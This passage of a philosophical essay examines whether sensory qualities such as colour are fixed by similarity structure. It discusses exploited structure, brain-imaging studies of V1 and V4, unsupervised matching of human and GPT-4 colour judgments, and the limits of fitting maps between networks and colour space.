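Rosenthal keeps the idea that a quality depends on its relations to other things and has no hidden nature of its own. But he specifies both the stimuli and the relation between them, so his account isn't purely structural.

We can use stimuli to distinguish qualities that have the same position in a structure. Reversing the row of five lights keeps every link between them, so A and E have the same position. Rosenthal has argued that qualities in symmetrical positions would be the same quality. That can't be right here, because the detector can discriminate A from E, and he holds that stimuli a perceiver can discriminate must produce different qualities. He would do better to say that one quality goes with the dimmest light and the other with the brightest. Young and colleagues maintain that the quality spaces of all the known senses are asymmetrical,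 even the scale of greys, because the lightest shade in a scene tends to look pure white. If so, the problem arises for the detector but not for us.

Suppose we build another detector that responds to infrared instead of visible light, and it gives the same table for five infrared lamps. On a purely structural account, any qualities it has are the same as those of the first detector. On Rosenthal's account they are different, because they enable the detectors to discriminate different stimuli. Clark disagrees with Rosenthal about cases like this. He thinks that if different stimuli came to produce the quality of orange, it would still be orange as long as it kept its place among the other colours.

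The disagreement is sharper for a person whose eyes have been replaced with infrared cameras that send her brain exactly the signals her eyes used to send. When a warm object produces the signals that a tomato once did, Clark can say that she has the quality of red. If Rosenthal's definition requires the quality of red to enable her to pick out red things, he has to say that her new qualities are different, although her brain is doing just what it did before. Clark's answer seems more plausible, which is a reason to look inside the system for whatever fixes the similarity relation.

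## Requiring that the rest of the system use the structure

The woman with infrared cameras for eyes has the same brain as before, and the later stages of her visual system still treat certain states as alike. Someone who agrees with Clark about her could say that two internal states are similar if the rest of the system treats them as similar. On this proposal, a structure counts only if it is exploited, meaning that its relations systematically affect what the rest of the system does. The idle disk doesn't qualify, because nothing responds to which cells we have listed as neighbours.

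The idea comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who was trying to explain how internal states represent things. His paper *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) proposes to count only the correspondences that a system relies on, such as a correspondence between distances on a map and distances in a town when someone uses the map to judge how far apart places are. Correspondences are far too common to explain representation by themselves, and many obvious ones play no part in how anyone uses the representations.

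### Bees and rats

A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, making more waggles the further away the nectar is. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, calls a system like this organised, because one rule links every dance to a distance and similar dances stand for similar distances. The rule also covers new cases, so a four-waggle dance would send other bees 400 metres even if no bee had ever found nectar at that distance.

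The dances therefore correspond to the distances, but the bees don't use the relations between dances. On the standard description, each bee responds to one dance at a time, and "no two dances are ever considered together". If one dance has four waggles and another has eight, no bee compares them to find out which nectar is closer.

Rats seem to do something more like reading a map. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, contains place cells, each of which becomes active when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat works out a route, cells for neighbouring places activate one another in chains, and the shortest chain between two cells corresponds to the shortest route between their places. Here the relation of one cell activating another affects where the rat goes.

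A structuralist about colour needs only part of Shea's idea, which he doesn't offer as a theory of sensory qualities. The rest of the system has to respond to the similarities between the states, but the structure of colour qualities doesn't have to match anything outside the perceiver.

### Choosing a measure by its effects

This requirement helps us choose among the three ways of ranking the states of the fruit-sorting machine's two colour units by similarity. Suppose that a third unit adds a tenth of the first unit's activity to the second's, and that the machine treats two fruits as more alike the closer their totals are. Red, at (4, 2), gives 2.4, orange, at (2, 5), gives 5.2, and yellow, at (12, 5), gives 6.2. Orange and yellow are therefore the most similar pair for this machine.

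Rescaling the network doesn't change the third unit's totals, so the original and rescaled networks have the same exploited structure. We therefore don't have to decide which network's Euclidean distances are more natural.

However, another part of the machine might use the same two units differently. If a fourth unit adds the first unit's activity to a tenth of the second's, the totals are 4.2 for red, 2.5 for orange and 12.5 for yellow, which makes red and orange the most similar pair. The same states can therefore have two exploited structures, so a structuralist has to say which use matters for the qualities.

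### From reports back to the brain

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, apply Shea's idea to experience. Their argument is addressed to structuralists like Lyre and runs as follows:

1. The structure of experience corresponds to some structure in the brain.
2. Under normal conditions, the similarities that people report correspond systematically to the structure of their experience.
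3. Premise 1 can account for premise 2 only if the brain structure that mirrors experience also shapes behaviour in a way that preserves the structure.
4. Therefore, if this kind of structuralism is to be empirically relevant, the brain structure must shape behaviour in this way.

The first premise is Lyre's view. The second is needed because researchers construct quality spaces from what people say and do, and cannot measure experience more directly. Paßler and Doerig allow for exceptions, such as people who are pressured to answer in a certain way, or who are conscious but too paralysed to answer.

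The third premise is the most open to doubt. An early stage of vision might shape both a person's reports and a separate brain structure that mirrors the experience. The reports would then match the experience even though that structure had no influence on them. But experiments based on reports could not then distinguish that structure from any other by-product of the early stage, so the argument still seems right about what structuralists can test.

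### Four criteria

Paßler and Doerig propose four criteria for deciding whether a brain structure could be the one that mirrors experience.

| Criterion | What it requires | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Changes in the structure affect later processing | The colours of the neurons themselves |
| Organisation | Small changes have small effects and large changes have large ones | Paul Revere's lanterns |
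| Exploitation | Later processing uses the relations between the states | The honeybee's dances |
| Contextualisation | We consider the structure together with the processes that feed into it and use it | A colour map studied in isolation |

Nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron, so painting the neurons would make no difference. Paßler and Doerig think the same is true of a neuron's position. In the visual cortex, neurons that respond to neighbouring parts of the scene tend to lie side by side. But if we could move a neuron without changing its connections, it and everything that depends on it would respond as before.

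Revere arranged for one lantern if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea. The signal affected what people did, but the choice of two lanterns for the sea was arbitrary. If he had used a brighter lantern for a larger army, the system would have been organised, and someone who slightly misjudged the brightness would have been only slightly wrong about the army's size.

### Eight colours in the scanner

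The comparison of V4 and V1 that Kob describes comes from an experiment by Brouwer and Heeger (2009), reported in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*. They showed five people eight hues, evenly spaced around a circle in CIELAB and equal in lightness, for 1.5 seconds at a time. Meanwhile, the participants watched a stream of letters at the centre of the screen and pressed a button whenever a black K followed a white one. A scanner recorded activity in small blocks of the visual cortex, so each colour produced a pattern with one number per block.

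The researchers first trained a program to identify the colour from the pattern. With data from all five people combined, it was right 93% of the time using visual area V1 and 73% using V4, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So V1 carried the most usable information about the colour on the screen.

Brouwer and Heeger reduced each pattern to the two numbers that captured the most variation and plotted the results. The colour circle appeared in the plot for V4. In V1, repeated showings of one colour gave tightly grouped points, but adjacent groups often belonged to dissimilar colours. To measure this, Brouwer and Heeger counted how many of each colour's two nearest groups belonged to its neighbours on the hue circle. V4 scored higher than V1 (p = 0.04, meaning a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time if the areas were alike).

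Another test supports the same conclusion. The researchers fitted a model of colour responses using seven of the eight colours, then used it to identify the eighth. Accuracy for V1 was 45%, compared with 81% when the model was fitted to all eight. Accuracy hardly fell for V4, which suggests that V4's response to orange lies between its responses to red and yellow.

Fink and colleagues require the brain activity underlying colour experience to preserve the similarities among colours, so they treat the match in V4 as evidence about where that experience occurs. They conclude from this structural similarity constraint that V4 is the best current candidate for colour experience, and that V1 probably processes colour at a stage before experience. They present this as a comparison between areas, since even V4 doesn't match the colour space perfectly. They also accept that the constraint is useless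 for very simple structures, such as the difference between feeling hungry and feeling full, which might have a match anywhere in the brain.

The experiment had only five participants, and the difference between the areas was less clear in each person than in the combined data. But Fink and colleagues report that the same researchers found the best match in V4 again in 2013, using a different colour space. The bigger problem is that the participants were looking for letters, a task that didn't depend on the colours, so the experiment can't show whether their brains used the similarities in V4 for anything.

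### A readout that discards the similarities

Paßler and Doerig agree that a close match is a useful clue, but point out that the best-matching area need not be the one whose structure the brain uses. They give the example of a winner-take-all readout, in which the next stage of processing keeps only the strongest signal. Suppose three groups of neurons respond best to red, orange and blue respectively, and each also responds a little to the other colours.

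| Light | Activity of the three groups | After the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (10, 7, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Orange | (7, 10, 2) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Blue | (1, 2, 10) | (0, 0, 1) |

Before the readout, red is about 4.4 units from orange and 13.7 from blue. After it, every pair is about 1.41 units (√2) apart, so orange is no more like red than blue is. A researcher who recorded from the three groups would still find the similarities, but nothing later in the system could use them. Paßler and Doerig note that researchers have proposed a readout of this kind for colour, so V4 might match the colour space without meeting the exploitation criterion.

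People judge orange to be more like red than like blue, so the brain must get the similarities from somewhere. If V4 had only a winner-take-all readout, the similarities would have to come from another area, or from later connections that link orange to red. Alternatively, one area might take only the strongest signal from V4, say to name a colour, while another uses the whole pattern to compare colours. Scans like these can't show which possibility is right. An experimenter who could push V4's response to orange towards its response to yellow could test whether the person then judged the two colours to be more alike.

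### The same space for colour and emotion

The fourth criterion covers structures that the brain uses in more than one way. On a common model, colour has a red–green axis and a yellow–blue axis. Psychologists also describe emotions with two axes, one from unpleasant to pleasant and one from calm to excited. Paßler and Doerig imagine two groups of neurons, one involved in colour vision and the other in emotion, whose activity forms exactly the same two-dimensional space.

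Suppose the state (1, 0) is pure red in the first group and pleasant, but neither calm nor excited, in the second. The state (0, 1) is then pure yellow in the first and excited, but neither pleasant nor unpleasant, in the second. Every pair of states in the first group is as far apart as the corresponding pair in the second, so we can't tell from the similarities which group is which.

The two groups of neurons can be distinguished by their connections to the rest of the system. The first group receives signals from the eyes and affects how the person matches and names colours, while the second affects emotional judgments. If a surgeon exchanged all the connections of the two groups, the neurons that used to deal with colour would deal with emotion, and vice versa. Paßler and Doerig conclude that a local structure doesn't determine what its axes stand for. They therefore reject the local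 theories that Fleming and Shea describe, on which the activity within a sensory area gives an experience its character. Researchers know that an area deals with colour because they chose coloured stimuli, but that information isn't in the area's pattern of similarities.

This requirement answers the worry that vision and another sense might share a structure. It adds a condition that isn't part of the similarity structure but still concerns how the system's states affect one another.

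### Structure that makes no difference to behaviour

Defenders of integrated information theory would reject the whole approach. They identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects that includes what inactive neurons could do. Paßler and Doerig object that we could change this structure without changing anyone's reports. We could add a loop of neurons that affects nothing outside it, inhibit a neuron that is already silent, or cut a connection that isn't carrying a signal.

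The theory's defenders can accept this and deny that it is an objection. On their view, reports are evidence about experience, but an experience doesn't consist in anything that reports reveal. They can add that premise 2 applies only under normal conditions, which a brain with extra loops doesn't meet. We trust reports because they usually fit the experience, but that doesn't guarantee that they would still fit after every alteration we can imagine.

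The silent neurons are also a weaker example than the isolated loop, because only the loop clearly makes no difference to any report. Inhibiting a neuron that responds only to green makes no difference while someone is looking at red. But if the inhibition lasts, the person may judge green differently the next time it appears. The structure of colour experience concerns all the colours someone can see, so a neuron can matter to it while silent.

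A similar difficulty affects the exploitation criterion. The earlier light detector gave the same results whether it subtracted one reading from the next or looked up the pair in a stored list. Subtraction uses the similarity between readings, but the lookup doesn't, because we could replace the readings with arbitrary symbols and rewrite the list to match. If a structure is irrelevant whenever we can change it without affecting behaviour, then the structure that subtraction exploits is irrelevant too.

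Paßler and Doerig could reply that the subtraction helps to produce the buzz, whereas an isolated loop doesn't help to produce anything. That difference is a good reason to look for the structures that produce people's judgments, but it doesn't show that other structures contribute nothing to experience. Their conclusion is about what structuralism needs to be testable, so a brain structure could meet all four criteria and still be only the best evidence of where the qualities are. A structuralist needs a further argument to show that exploitation is part of what a quality is. The strongest is probably that exploitation picks out a definite relation and so avoids Newman's objection, but several other remedies also do that.

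Exploitation may also be too weak a condition. The detector that subtracts readings uses a relation between its states. If its buzzer got louder as the difference grew, it would also respond to degrees of similarity. Requiring exploitation therefore excludes the idle disk but not a photodiode attached to a simple circuit.

### What is left for similarity to do

The colour and emotion example raises another problem for structuralists. If the connections determine that a state belongs to colour and not to emotion, they may also determine which colour it is. The state for red has its own typical causes, such as ripe tomatoes, and its own typical effects, such as calling something red. We could perhaps identify it by these causes and effects, without mentioning its similarity to orange.

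Once a space's connections to the rest of the system settle that one axis runs from green to red and the other from blue to yellow, the coordinates (1, 0) already specify red. We can work out from the coordinates that red is closer to orange than to green, but we don't need to know this to identify the state. This is a difficulty for the obvious reply that the connections make a space a colour space and the position within it makes a state red.

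We can test the reply by imagining two people who make the same similarity judgments about colours. One makes them by comparing patterns of activity. The other has a separate signal for each colour, all equally similar to each other, and a stored list of which colours to call similar. If both have the same qualities, the similarity between internal states isn't what makes the qualities what they are. If their qualities differ, similarity does matter, but their judgments can't reveal the difference, and Paßler and Doerig wanted to avoid relying on such differences.

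A structuralist could deny that anyone could work like the second person. The list would have to cover every pair of colours, and a million colours make about 500 billion pairs. Using similar signals for similar colours also has practical advantages, because a small error in a signal leads to only a small mistake. These are good reasons to expect brains to use similarity and for researchers to look for it, but not to think that similarity makes red what it is.

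In the related debate about representation, many philosophers hold that systems that exploit a structure represent things in a distinctive way, quite unlike simple detectors. Artiga (2026) doubts that exploiting a structure makes so great a difference. If he is right, it would be surprising if it separated systems with sensory qualities from systems without them.

Structuralists also have to decide how much of the context to include. If it extends to the stimuli, the woman with infrared cameras has new qualities, and the account is close to Rosenthal's. If it stops at the signals entering her brain, she keeps her old ones, as Clark would say. But Clark denied that any set of causes and effects is unique to sensations of orange, so he could not use the connections to identify the quality, even though doing so would give him the answer he wants.

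## How easily similarity structures can be matched in brains and networks

Researchers who look for colour space in a brain or an artificial network have to choose how to compare similarity structures, and some methods let them adjust much more than others to improve the match. If a method allows too much freedom, Newman's objection applies again, because anyone who can choose any relation between a system's states can choose one that matches colour space.

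### What each method holds fixed

Suppose we show the same 24 colours to a person and to a network. The person rates how different the colours in each pair look, which gives 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 distances. The network has 512 units, so each colour produces a list of 512 numbers, called features. The methods below for matching the two structures are ordered from least to most flexible.

| Method | What the researcher can adjust | What stays fixed |
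|---|---|---|
| Comparing distance matrices | Nothing | Which colours are partners, and the distances |
| Rotation | The orientation of one set of points | Which colours are partners, and the distances |
| Unsupervised matching | Which colours are partners | The distances |
| Reweighted features | How much each feature counts | Which colours are partners, and the list of features |
| Linear regression | How much each feature adds to each colour coordinate | Which colours are partners, and the rule that a coordinate is a weighted sum |
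| Unrestricted nonlinear map | The whole rule that turns features into coordinates | Which colours are partners |

To compare distance matrices, we compute the correlation between the person's 276 distances and the network's. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. We first have to choose how to measure distance in the network, and this choice can change the correlation, but after that there is nothing to adjust.

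To match two sets of colours by rotation, we plot both as points, then turn or reflect one set until its points lie as close as possible to their partners in the other. Turning or reflecting a set doesn't change the distances within it, so it can't create a match between sets whose distances differ.

Unsupervised matching also keeps the distances, but doesn't assume that the person's red corresponds to the network's red. A computer looks for the best-fitting pairing among the roughly 6 × 10²³ ways to pair 24 colours with 24 colours.

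Reweighting features means multiplying each one by a weight before computing the distances. Paßler and Doerig mention this as a way to allow for differences between people and contexts. But in the fruit-sorting machine, rescaling one unit was enough to change which colours were most alike, and here we can rescale 512. Each squared distance is a weighted sum of 512 squared differences, so matching the distances means solving 276 equations with 512 unknowns. With random features, there is almost always an exact solution, though it may need negative weights, which a researcher can forbid.

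### Fitting colour space to random numbers

Linear regression is even more flexible, and we can prove that it fits the colours' positions even from random numbers. Let X be a table of random numbers with 24 rows, one for each colour, and 512 columns. Let Y be a table of the colours' real positions in colour space, with 24 rows and three columns. We want a table of weights W such that XW = Y.

1. The rows of X almost certainly have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others.
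2. The 24 × 24 matrix XXᵀ therefore has an inverse.
3. Let W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y.
4. Then XW = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y = Y.

The map reproduces all 72 coordinates exactly, and therefore all 276 distances, although the features have nothing to do with colour. It would work equally well if we first shuffled the colour names. The random features have the structure of colour space under the relation "this far apart after we apply W", but only because we chose W to give them that structure. Newman's proof copies a relation from one collection to another in the same way.

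An unrestricted map needs only one feature, rather than 512, if that feature has a different value for each colour, because the map can be a list that assigns a position to each value. A linear map guarantees an exact fit only when there are at least as many features as colours. With ten features, it would have only 30 weights to fit 72 coordinates, so it could not reproduce most arrangements of the colours.

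We can expose the trick by fitting the map to 23 of the colours and using it to predict the position of the 24th, say orange. Under the formula for W, the prediction is a weighted sum of the 23 known positions, and colours whose features are more similar to those of orange generally get more weight. Random features resemble one another only by chance, so the weights are small and unrelated to hue. If we measure positions from the centre of the colours, the prediction will typically be only about a fifth as far out as a real colour, in a direction unrelated to orange. If the features varied smoothly with hue, those for red and yellow would be among the most similar to those for orange, and the prediction would probably fall near the right place. Brouwer and Heeger ran a similar test by leaving out one of their eight colours.

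However, a map may predict held-out colours well even when the network has learned nothing. Suppose we feed a network with random connections the amounts of red, green and blue light in each colour. Similar lights will tend to produce similar features, so a map fitted to 23 colours may predict the 24th quite well. This match comes from structure in the stimuli rather than from an accident of fitting. To find out how much training has added, we need to run the same test on an untrained copy of the network.

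### Matching colours without labels

If we pair colours by stimulus, we assume that one person's experience of a red patch corresponds to another person's experience of the same patch. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, avoided this assumption by using a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for the matching Γ that gives the smallest value of

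GWD = min over Γ of Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in one structure, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l in the other. Γᵢₖ is the share of colour i that the matching assigns to colour k. For every pair of colours in one structure and every pair in the other, we square the difference between their distances, weight it by how strongly Γ matches i with k and j with l, and add up the results. If Γ matches the colours one to one, the total is zero exactly when each pair of colours is the same distance apart as the pair it is matched with, and in that case the matching is an isomorphism.

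Nobody can check every matching, so the computer starts from many random ones, improves each, and keeps the one with the lowest total. This search might miss the best matching. The researchers use the colour names only afterwards, like held-out data, to count how many colours the computer has matched with themselves.

This method can find differences that a correlation hides. Suppose that for one person, red, orange and yellow lie in that order on a line, one unit apart, and so do green, blue and purple, while every warm colour is ten units from every cool one. A second person has the same structure with orange and yellow swapped and blue and purple swapped. The correlation between their distances is 0.99, because the large gap between warm and cool colours outweighs the smaller differences within each group. But any matching that makes the distances agree pairs orange with yellow or purple,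 and it also mismatches yellow, blue and purple.

The method works only if the structure has little symmetry. On the circle of six hues, all 12 automorphisms preserve every distance, but on average they match only one hue of the six with itself, which is no better than guessing. A high rate of correct matches is therefore evidence that the real colour structure lacks this kind of symmetry, as structuralism requires.

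Kawakita and colleagues collected judgments about 93 colours online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-atypical people, most of whom probably had red–green deficiencies. The colours form 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 pairs. The researchers therefore pooled judgments within groups of 128 people and compared pairs of groups with no members in common. They repeated each comparison with 20 random selections, starting from 200 initial matchings each time.

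| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | Right colour in top three | Right colour in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Matching succeeded between groups of the same kind, and most errors paired a colour with a similar one. Matching typical with atypical groups mostly failed, although the distances in one such pair correlated at 0.66. In the atypical structure, reddish and greenish colours lay close together.

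A failure like this doesn't measure how much two structures differ. Kawakita and colleagues simulated structures whose distances correlated at about 0.7, and the rate of correct matches ranged from nearly perfect to chance. A local difference can be enough to change which overall matching is best.

Pooling also hides differences between individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, fitted a separate three-dimensional space to each participant's judgments of 58 colours. These personal spaces had a significant advantage in predicting held-out judgments by the same person, which suggests that people's structures vary.

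Noise in the data can look like a difference in structure. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, re-examined a study that had found small differences between children's and adults' colour similarity structures, and showed that noisier data from the younger children could explain them.

### People and language models

The same method can compare people with machines. In an earlier paper, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models the 93 colours as hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue light. Each model rated the difference between the colours in each pair from 0 to 7, and the researchers averaged its ratings over five runs.

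Two standard colour spaces served as controls. RGB uses the amounts of red, green and blue light directly, and CIELAB approximates how different two colours look to people. If a language model only computed distances from the colour codes, it should do no better than these controls.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
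| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with atypical colour vision | 0.57 | 7.5% |

CIELAB correlates with human judgments almost as well as GPT-4 does, but it does little better than chance when the computer has to find each colour's partner. GPT-4 must therefore have learned something about colour similarity that the two formulas don't capture. When the researchers gave a version of GPT-4 coloured patches instead of codes, the matching rate was slightly lower.

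GPT-4's 91.4% is far above the 51% for two groups of people, but that doesn't mean GPT-4 is more like people than people are like one another. The researchers averaged over all 426 people in this study, instead of 128 at a time, so the human data were probably much less noisy.

Newman's objection doesn't make this result trivial, because the researchers decided to use the models' ratings before they knew what structure the ratings would have. But the ratings are answers to questions, and the researchers had no access to GPT-4's internal states. The ratings therefore don't show that GPT-4 has internal states for red and orange that are similar in any interesting sense.

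In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) examined the internal activity of smaller models that are open to inspection, including LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-7B. These models process text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Singh and Chopra gave each model a short phrase containing a hex code, recorded its activity in every layer, and measured the cosine similarity between the states for different colours. They drew a two-dimensional map for each layer and compared it with a map of human judgments by rotating one to fit the other. They also computed the correlation between the full sets of model and human distances.

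For colour, a clear circle like the human one appeared in the early to middle layers and faded later. In one model, Qwen-3-4B, the match partly recovered in deeper layers before fading again. Singh and Chopra found similar patterns for pitch and taste, and a more lasting one for emotion. For taste, the rotated maps matched well but the correlations were lower, which is possible because a two-dimensional map can show the overall arrangement correctly even when individual distances are wrong.

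The circle is a real feature of these models under cosine similarity, but the match is less impressive for two reasons. First, a researcher who reports the best of 32 layers has had 32 chances to find a match, even without fitting a map. Choosing the layer with some colours and testing it on others would fix this. Second, hex codes already contain information about similarity, since they list amounts of red, green and blue light, so an untrained copy of the model would be a useful control. If the circle fades before the model produces its answer, we also need to find out whether later layers use it, under the exploitation requirement. Singh and Chopra say that a geometric match isn't evidence of human-like perception.

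Other comparisons show that a strict method can fail to find a match. *Color Me Correctly* (2025) compares the distances between eleven basic colour words in a text model with distances in several colour spaces, and finds only weak correlations, although the words cluster by hue. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applies unsupervised matching to people's visual judgments and verbal descriptions of materials. The two structures match by broad category but not item by item. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human colour judgments, using both correlation and unsupervised matching, and that the closest was CLIP, a network trained on images together with their captions.

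### High scores without the information

Even a method that leaves little to adjust can give a misleading score. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random numbers and gradually changed them until their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains scored close to the maximum of 1. They then tested whether a simple program could recover the same information from the artificial data as from the real recordings. They used five sets of recordings and several common measures of similarity.

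In one experiment, monkeys watched moving coloured dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. A program could tell from the real recordings which one a monkey was attending to. It did worse on artificial data optimised to match the recordings under linear regression or centred kernel alignment (CKA), even when the similarity score was near 1. CKA compares two tables of similarities between responses, so there is no map to fit. For linear regression, holding out some of the experimental conditions didn't always help, because the result still depended on how strongly the researchers penalised large weights.

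CKA fails in this way because it gives too much weight to whatever varies most. Cloos and colleagues derived formulas for how similarity scores change when noise replaces one component of the data. Suppose an area's responses have a variance of 9 for brightness and 1 for hue. If noise of the same size replaces the hue component, their formulas give a CKA of 9² / (9² + 1²) ≈ 0.99, even though all the information about hue is gone. Angular Procrustes, a score based on rotation, falls to about 0.71.

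Angular Procrustes is harder to satisfy than CKA. In one set of recordings, Cloos and colleagues found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. No single threshold marks a good match. In one experiment, a score of 0.5 was enough to recover most of the relevant information, while another required more than 0.8. The measures also gave different results for which of several trained networks were most like the brain.

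The experiment with optimised noise shows that data can score 0.99 and still lack exactly what a structuralist about colour is looking for. It is safer to check whether the data preserve each of hue, brightness and saturation than to rely on one score for the whole space.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Comparing structures can't show what a system does with them, so researchers also change part of a network's internal state and check whether its output changes as they expect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of this method called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

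In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The network should answer "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task stores one fact, namely whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and then outputs the other name. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher fits an alignment map, which translates the network's internal states into a form in which certain numbers are supposed to store that fact. The test then goes as follows:

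1. Run the network on two sentences and record its internal state for each.
2. Apply the alignment map to both states.
3. Replace the numbers that are supposed to store the fact in one state with those from the other.
4. Apply the map in reverse and let the network finish its computation from the altered state.
5. Check whether its output is the one the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

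The score is the percentage of trials in which the outputs agree. The researcher trains only the map and leaves the network unchanged.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a network that performs a task can be matched with any algorithm for that task if the map between them can be as complex as we like. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, and that each input leads to a different internal state in every layer. It also assumes that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order.

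This works, roughly, because the map can identify the input from the network's state if every input leaves a different state. The map can then work out whatever the algorithm would have stored. When the algorithm requires a particular output, the map can choose a state that produces it. The theorem assumes more than Newman's, which requires only enough members, and it doesn't apply to the idle disk, which has no inputs or outputs. But the method is similar, because a map fitted to the desired result does the computation that the network was supposed to do.

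In practice, nobody can train a map of unlimited complexity, so Sutter and colleagues tested three realistic kinds: maps that leave each unit as it is, rotations, and nonlinear maps made from small reversible networks. On the task with names, they used language models of four sizes, and only the two largest had learned the task. The nonlinear maps reached a perfect score even on untrained models of every size, whose connections were still random. For the largest model, rotations came close to a perfect score only once it was fully trained.

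In another task, a small network had to compare two pairs of inputs and decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. With the most complex map, a network with random connections scored over 80%. But for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, even the nonlinear map scored only about 50%, probably because it wasn't complex enough.

These results affect how we can test the requirement that a system use its similarity structure. Intervening on a state seems to show that the rest of the system responds to it. But if we use a complex map to define which change to the network counts as "moving orange towards yellow", that change may just be whichever one produces the right output. To show that a network uses the similarity between orange and yellow, we have to specify that similarity independently of the output we hope to get.

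### Where to set the limit

Held-out data help here too. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, it scored poorly because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading the stored fact. But the maps did generalise to new sentences made from familiar names, so it matters what we hold out. For colour, holding out a second showing of the same red would make the test too easy. Holding out all the oranges would be a better test, and holding out a whole range of brightness would be better still.

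Researchers can also fit the map to something other than colour. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels did this in an experiment on 15 people, described in PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*. They aligned the participants' brains using only scans of how each brain responded to black-and-white patterns in different parts of the visual field. The participants also saw red, green and yellow rings, each at two levels of brightness. Bannert and Bartels could then predict which colour someone was seeing by comparing that person's brain activity with other participants' responses. The alignment couldn't have been chosen to make the colours match, since it involved no colours. The experiment shows that people's brains respond to these colours in similar ways, but three colours are too few to test a detailed similarity structure.

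An untrained network is a good control for what learning adds. If it already has the structure of colour space because its inputs do, then a match to that structure is no evidence that a network has learned to see colour as we do. But a structuralist can't dismiss the untrained network's match just because nobody trained it, so a network doesn't have to outperform the control for its match to count.

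The most common safeguard is to allow only linear maps, because each unit in the next layer of a network also starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear map can extract the hue of a colour from a layer, a single unit in the next layer could too. But that doesn't mean that any unit does, and our 512 random features show how much of a match can come from the linear map itself.

Linear maps may also miss structures that a network uses, since several layers together can compute nonlinear functions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists consider linear maps too permissive and others needlessly restrictive. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have stored them in a clearly nonlinear way. According to the paper, nobody had yet found a clear case of such storage in a large pretrained language model.

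Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy and have to decide case by case. They noticed that the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with a model's performance during training. This inclined them to trust linear maps more, but they couldn't give an argument for doing so.

A structuralist who requires exploitation can do better by taking the map from the system instead of fitting one. We did this with the fruit-sorting machine when we used a third unit's totals to decide which colours the machine treated as alike. The machine's own connections fix those totals, so a researcher can't adjust them to fit colour space. Unlike a limit on complexity, this limit is principled, because it allows whatever the system computes, linear or not, and nothing else. Its drawback is that researchers need to know the system's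 connections, which they can read in an artificial network but not in a whole human brain.

### Shared structure and shared quality

A match shows that two systems share a structure if the comparison fixes the relation in advance, leaves little room to adjust it, and survives tests on new colours. Kawakita and colleagues don't conclude that the systems also share qualities. They treat a match as necessary for having the same experiences, as do Hendren and colleagues. Bartels likewise told Science News, in *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, that his findings can't answer the question of how it feels to see red.

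If qualities have intrinsic natures, two people's similarity structures can match even though their colour experiences differ. Someone with an inverted spectrum would rate the similarity of every pair of colours as we do, so a computer comparing the ratings would match her experience of red things with ours. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, adds that although language models can produce colour structures that match ours, it doesn't follow that they have colour experiences.

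Even someone who makes the ontic claim, and so denies that an inverted spectrum is possible, can't conclude from the experiments that two people have the same qualities. As Kawakita and colleagues point out, similarity judgments may partly reflect what people know about colour words. Two people's judgments could therefore be more alike than their experiences. GPT-4's ratings make this a serious possibility, because they show that a system can learn much of the human colour structure from text and pictures.

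It is less clear that two people's structures must match for them to share an experience. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that if the structures don't match exactly, the experiences must differ. That seems right for the range of experiences as a whole. But on Rosenthal's view, though not on Fink and colleagues', people with typical and atypical colour vision could still have the same experience of blue, even though the computer failed to match their colour spaces. Deciding between these views would require comparing parts of the two structures separately, rather than using a single matching rate for all 93 colours.

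## Which machines would have sensory qualities under each requirement

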